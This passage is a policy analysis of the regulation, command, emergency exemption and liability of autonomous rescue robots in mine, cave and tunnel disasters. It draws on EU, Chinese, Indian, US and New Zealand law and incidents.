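*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or first used in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, and replaces a 2006 directive. Member states can add rules to protect people while they use machines, and they still decide who commands a rescue.

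The regulation's list of exclusions does not mention rescue, so the regulation should cover most ground robots built for rescue. It excludes machines specially designed for the military or police, so an army bomb-disposal robot like those at Pike River would probably be exempt even if rescuers borrowed it. Drones may come under aviation law instead.

An organisation that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so a rescue service could not avoid the rules by improvising one. A whole team of robots might also count as a single machine, because the definition includes machines arranged and controlled to work "as an integral whole". The manufacturer would then have to consider hazards between robots, such as one blocking another's way out.

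According to HMS Networks, which sells industrial communications equipment, autonomous mobile machinery must be able to send information to a remote supervisor, who must be able to stop it. Neither is possible when a robot loses contact underground, so the requirement suits a warehouse much better than a damaged mine. A manufacturer could argue that an automatic stop or return gives equivalent protection.

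Under the human oversight duty in the EU's AI Act, people must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. This duty would originally have applied directly to AI in machinery, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed most of the Act's direct duties for such AI. It directed the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead, covering human oversight, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

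| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, including emergency dispatch and triage |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

The second date is 16 months later than originally planned, which could matter for software that decides which casualties rescuers should reach first. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups also asked to delay the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements because the relevant standards were not ready. The July changes did not include that delay.

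The 2028 requirements may not clearly cover software that looks for survivors. They apply to AI that is the machine or a safety component. Software counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people, or if its failure endangers them. Under the July regulation, software meant only to assist the user does not have a safety function. A manufacturer might therefore describe a survivor detector as an aid to the operator, although its failure could leave someone to die.

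The matching requirements also leave out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as assigning competent people to oversee it, so they would bind the robot's manufacturer but not the rescue service. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* warns that the effect of these requirements will depend on what the European Commission writes.

### China's plan and India's purchase

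China certifies equipment for coal mines before use, and MSRBOTS went through this process. On 10 August 2026, the country's economic planning and energy agencies announced a plan to replace people with robots in hazardous mining jobs, particularly at mines that are prone to disasters or have had major accidents. Zhang (2026), in *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines*, reported that the plan also calls for breakthroughs in autonomous decision-making. Industry observers named rescue as one of the priorities. That May, DEEP Robotics held a rescue drill in a mine tunnel with a provincial emergency department, using a robot with both wheels and legs.

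As Zhang describes it, the plan promotes the use of robots but does not specify who would approve them for a rescue or order them in. It could still affect rescues, because more mines would have robots underground when an accident happened. A command centre might want to send an inspection robot that survived an explosion to look for people. But the robot's certificate applies to an undamaged machine, and the blast may have cracked its housing. Rescuers should treat the robot as unapproved until someone has inspected it, which may be impossible while it is underground.

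In India, officials turned to a private firm's robots during the SLBC tunnel rescue. By 9 March 2025 they had allocated ₹4 crore (40 million rupees) for robots, according to South First's *Rescue operations at SLBC tunnel make progress with robotic assistance* (2025). On 8 March the operation involved 525 people from organisations including the military, disaster response forces, the railways and a coal company. The state's chief minister was due to lead a review three days later. The article mentions no check of whether the robots were safe to use in the tunnel, though one may have taken place unreported.

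Officials who have just spent a large sum on robots during a rescue may feel pressure to use them and be slow to withdraw one that isn't working. The contract should therefore name the person who can order the firm's operators to stop, and that person should not be the one who approved the purchase.

### Caves and tunnels

According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, US mining law applies to mines whose products enter commerce, or whose operations or products affect it. That would not normally include a wild cave or a road tunnel under construction. Workplace safety law covers the tunnel's builders, but MSHA's equipment approval and its power to direct a rescue would not usually apply in either place. Gas can be just as dangerous in these places as in a mine, as the explosion in the Sikkim hydropower tunnel showed.

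The EU's product rules have an advantage here because they apply to the machine wherever people use it, but they do not specify who is in command. In Laos the government called off the cave search, in Nepal the army led a rescue effort in the tunnels, and at SLBC many agencies worked together. Any of these arrangements could work if everyone knows who can launch a robot and who can stop it. If the cave or tunnel may contain gas, the person who can launch the robot also needs a mining specialist to assess the risk of ignition.

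Agreements about command need regular renewal. After a viewing platform collapsed in 1995 at Cave Creek, on New Zealand's West Coast, an inquiry recommended a regional disaster plan with clear leadership. The region's 2005 emergency plan covered mine accidents and expected the police to lead. The 2010 edition, in force in the year of the Pike River mine explosion, had no such provision.

### Exemptions in an emergency

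Supporters of emergency exemptions can point out that trapped people cannot wait for certification. Few approved robots exist, and the nearest may be a day's travel away. Most importantly, if the rules bar an unapproved robot, managers may send people instead.

However, people under pressure are poor judges of which safety rules they can ignore. The Pike River mine's records contained at least 14 reports of workers bypassing gas sensors. One worker admitted covering a sensor with a plastic bag, partly to avoid waiting for an electrician. Rescuers with families waiting outside would be under far more pressure to disable a robot's methane cut-off. Easy exemptions would also give manufacturers less reason to pay for certification, so fewer approved robots might be available at the next accident.

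Existing law offers little guidance on waiving equipment approval in a rescue. Sections 103(j) and 103(k) give MSHA broad powers in a rescue but do not mention such waivers. The Machinery Regulation now defines "crisis-relevant goods" and an "internal market emergency mode", but these terms concern crises in the EU's single market, and one mine accident is unlikely to qualify.

Regulators would do better to decide most exemptions in advance. They could examine a robot that falls short of full approval and issue a conditional permit, such as one allowing use only where methane stays below 1 per cent and an explosion could reach nobody. During a rescue, the incident controller would only have to check that the conditions held. A robot that no regulator has examined should be exempted only if measurements show that the air along its whole route cannot explode. The permit should end with the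 rescue, and the regulator should publish the reasons for it, so that exemptions do not become routine.

### Who answers for harm

If an autonomous robot injures a trapped person, several people may share responsibility, depending on who could have prevented the harm.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot broke a limit set before launch | Manufacturer | Software version, limits and movements |
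| The limits did not suit the mine | Incident controller who approved the plan | The plan, gas readings and expert advice |
| Someone disabled a safety device | The person who did it, and anyone who ordered it | Maintenance and settings history |
| The supervisor missed an alert about a person | Rescue service, if the workload was too high; otherwise the supervisor | When each alert appeared and when the supervisor opened it |
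| The robot missed a person and the search ended | Incident controller; manufacturer, if it overstated the detection rate | Sensor coverage, pictures and test results |

A false report that an area is empty is the hardest case to judge. Unlike an accident in which a robot crushes someone, it leaves no injury as evidence, and if a missed person later dies, investigators may be unable to tell whether that person could have survived. Suppose a missed miner would have had a 30 per cent chance of survival if the search had continued. A court that asks whether the error more likely than not caused the death would find that it did not. Ten such errors would cause three deaths on average, yet nobody might be liable for any of them. Regulators should therefore investigate every false report of an empty area, even when nobody can prove that it caused a death.

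Fear of being sued could also stop rescuers from using a robot that would help. New Zealand's fire service has limited liability for damage it causes in good faith during a rescue, and the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy recommended the same protection for the Mines Rescue Service. Such protection makes sense for rescuers, who have to decide quickly with poor information, but less so for a manufacturer, which had time to test the robot. If the law protects rescuers, it should also give injured people another way to get compensation, such as a public fund.

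### What to record

Someone in the command centre should write down each order to launch, redirect or abandon a robot, who gave it, and what that person knew at the time. Memory is less reliable than a written record. White could not say exactly which of the mine's emergency duty cards he had given out, to whom or when. The robots' clocks should match the command centre's, or investigators will struggle to tell whether a warning came before or after a decision.

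Investigators also need intact evidence. In the Big Ridge case, an inspector alleged that the company had destroyed evidence by continuing to mine in the accident area. Restarting or repairing a recovered robot could similarly erase its last readings, so a technician should copy its memory first, with an independent investigator present.

Rescue services should publish a short account of every mission, including those where nothing went wrong. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether three failures happened in five missions or in five hundred.
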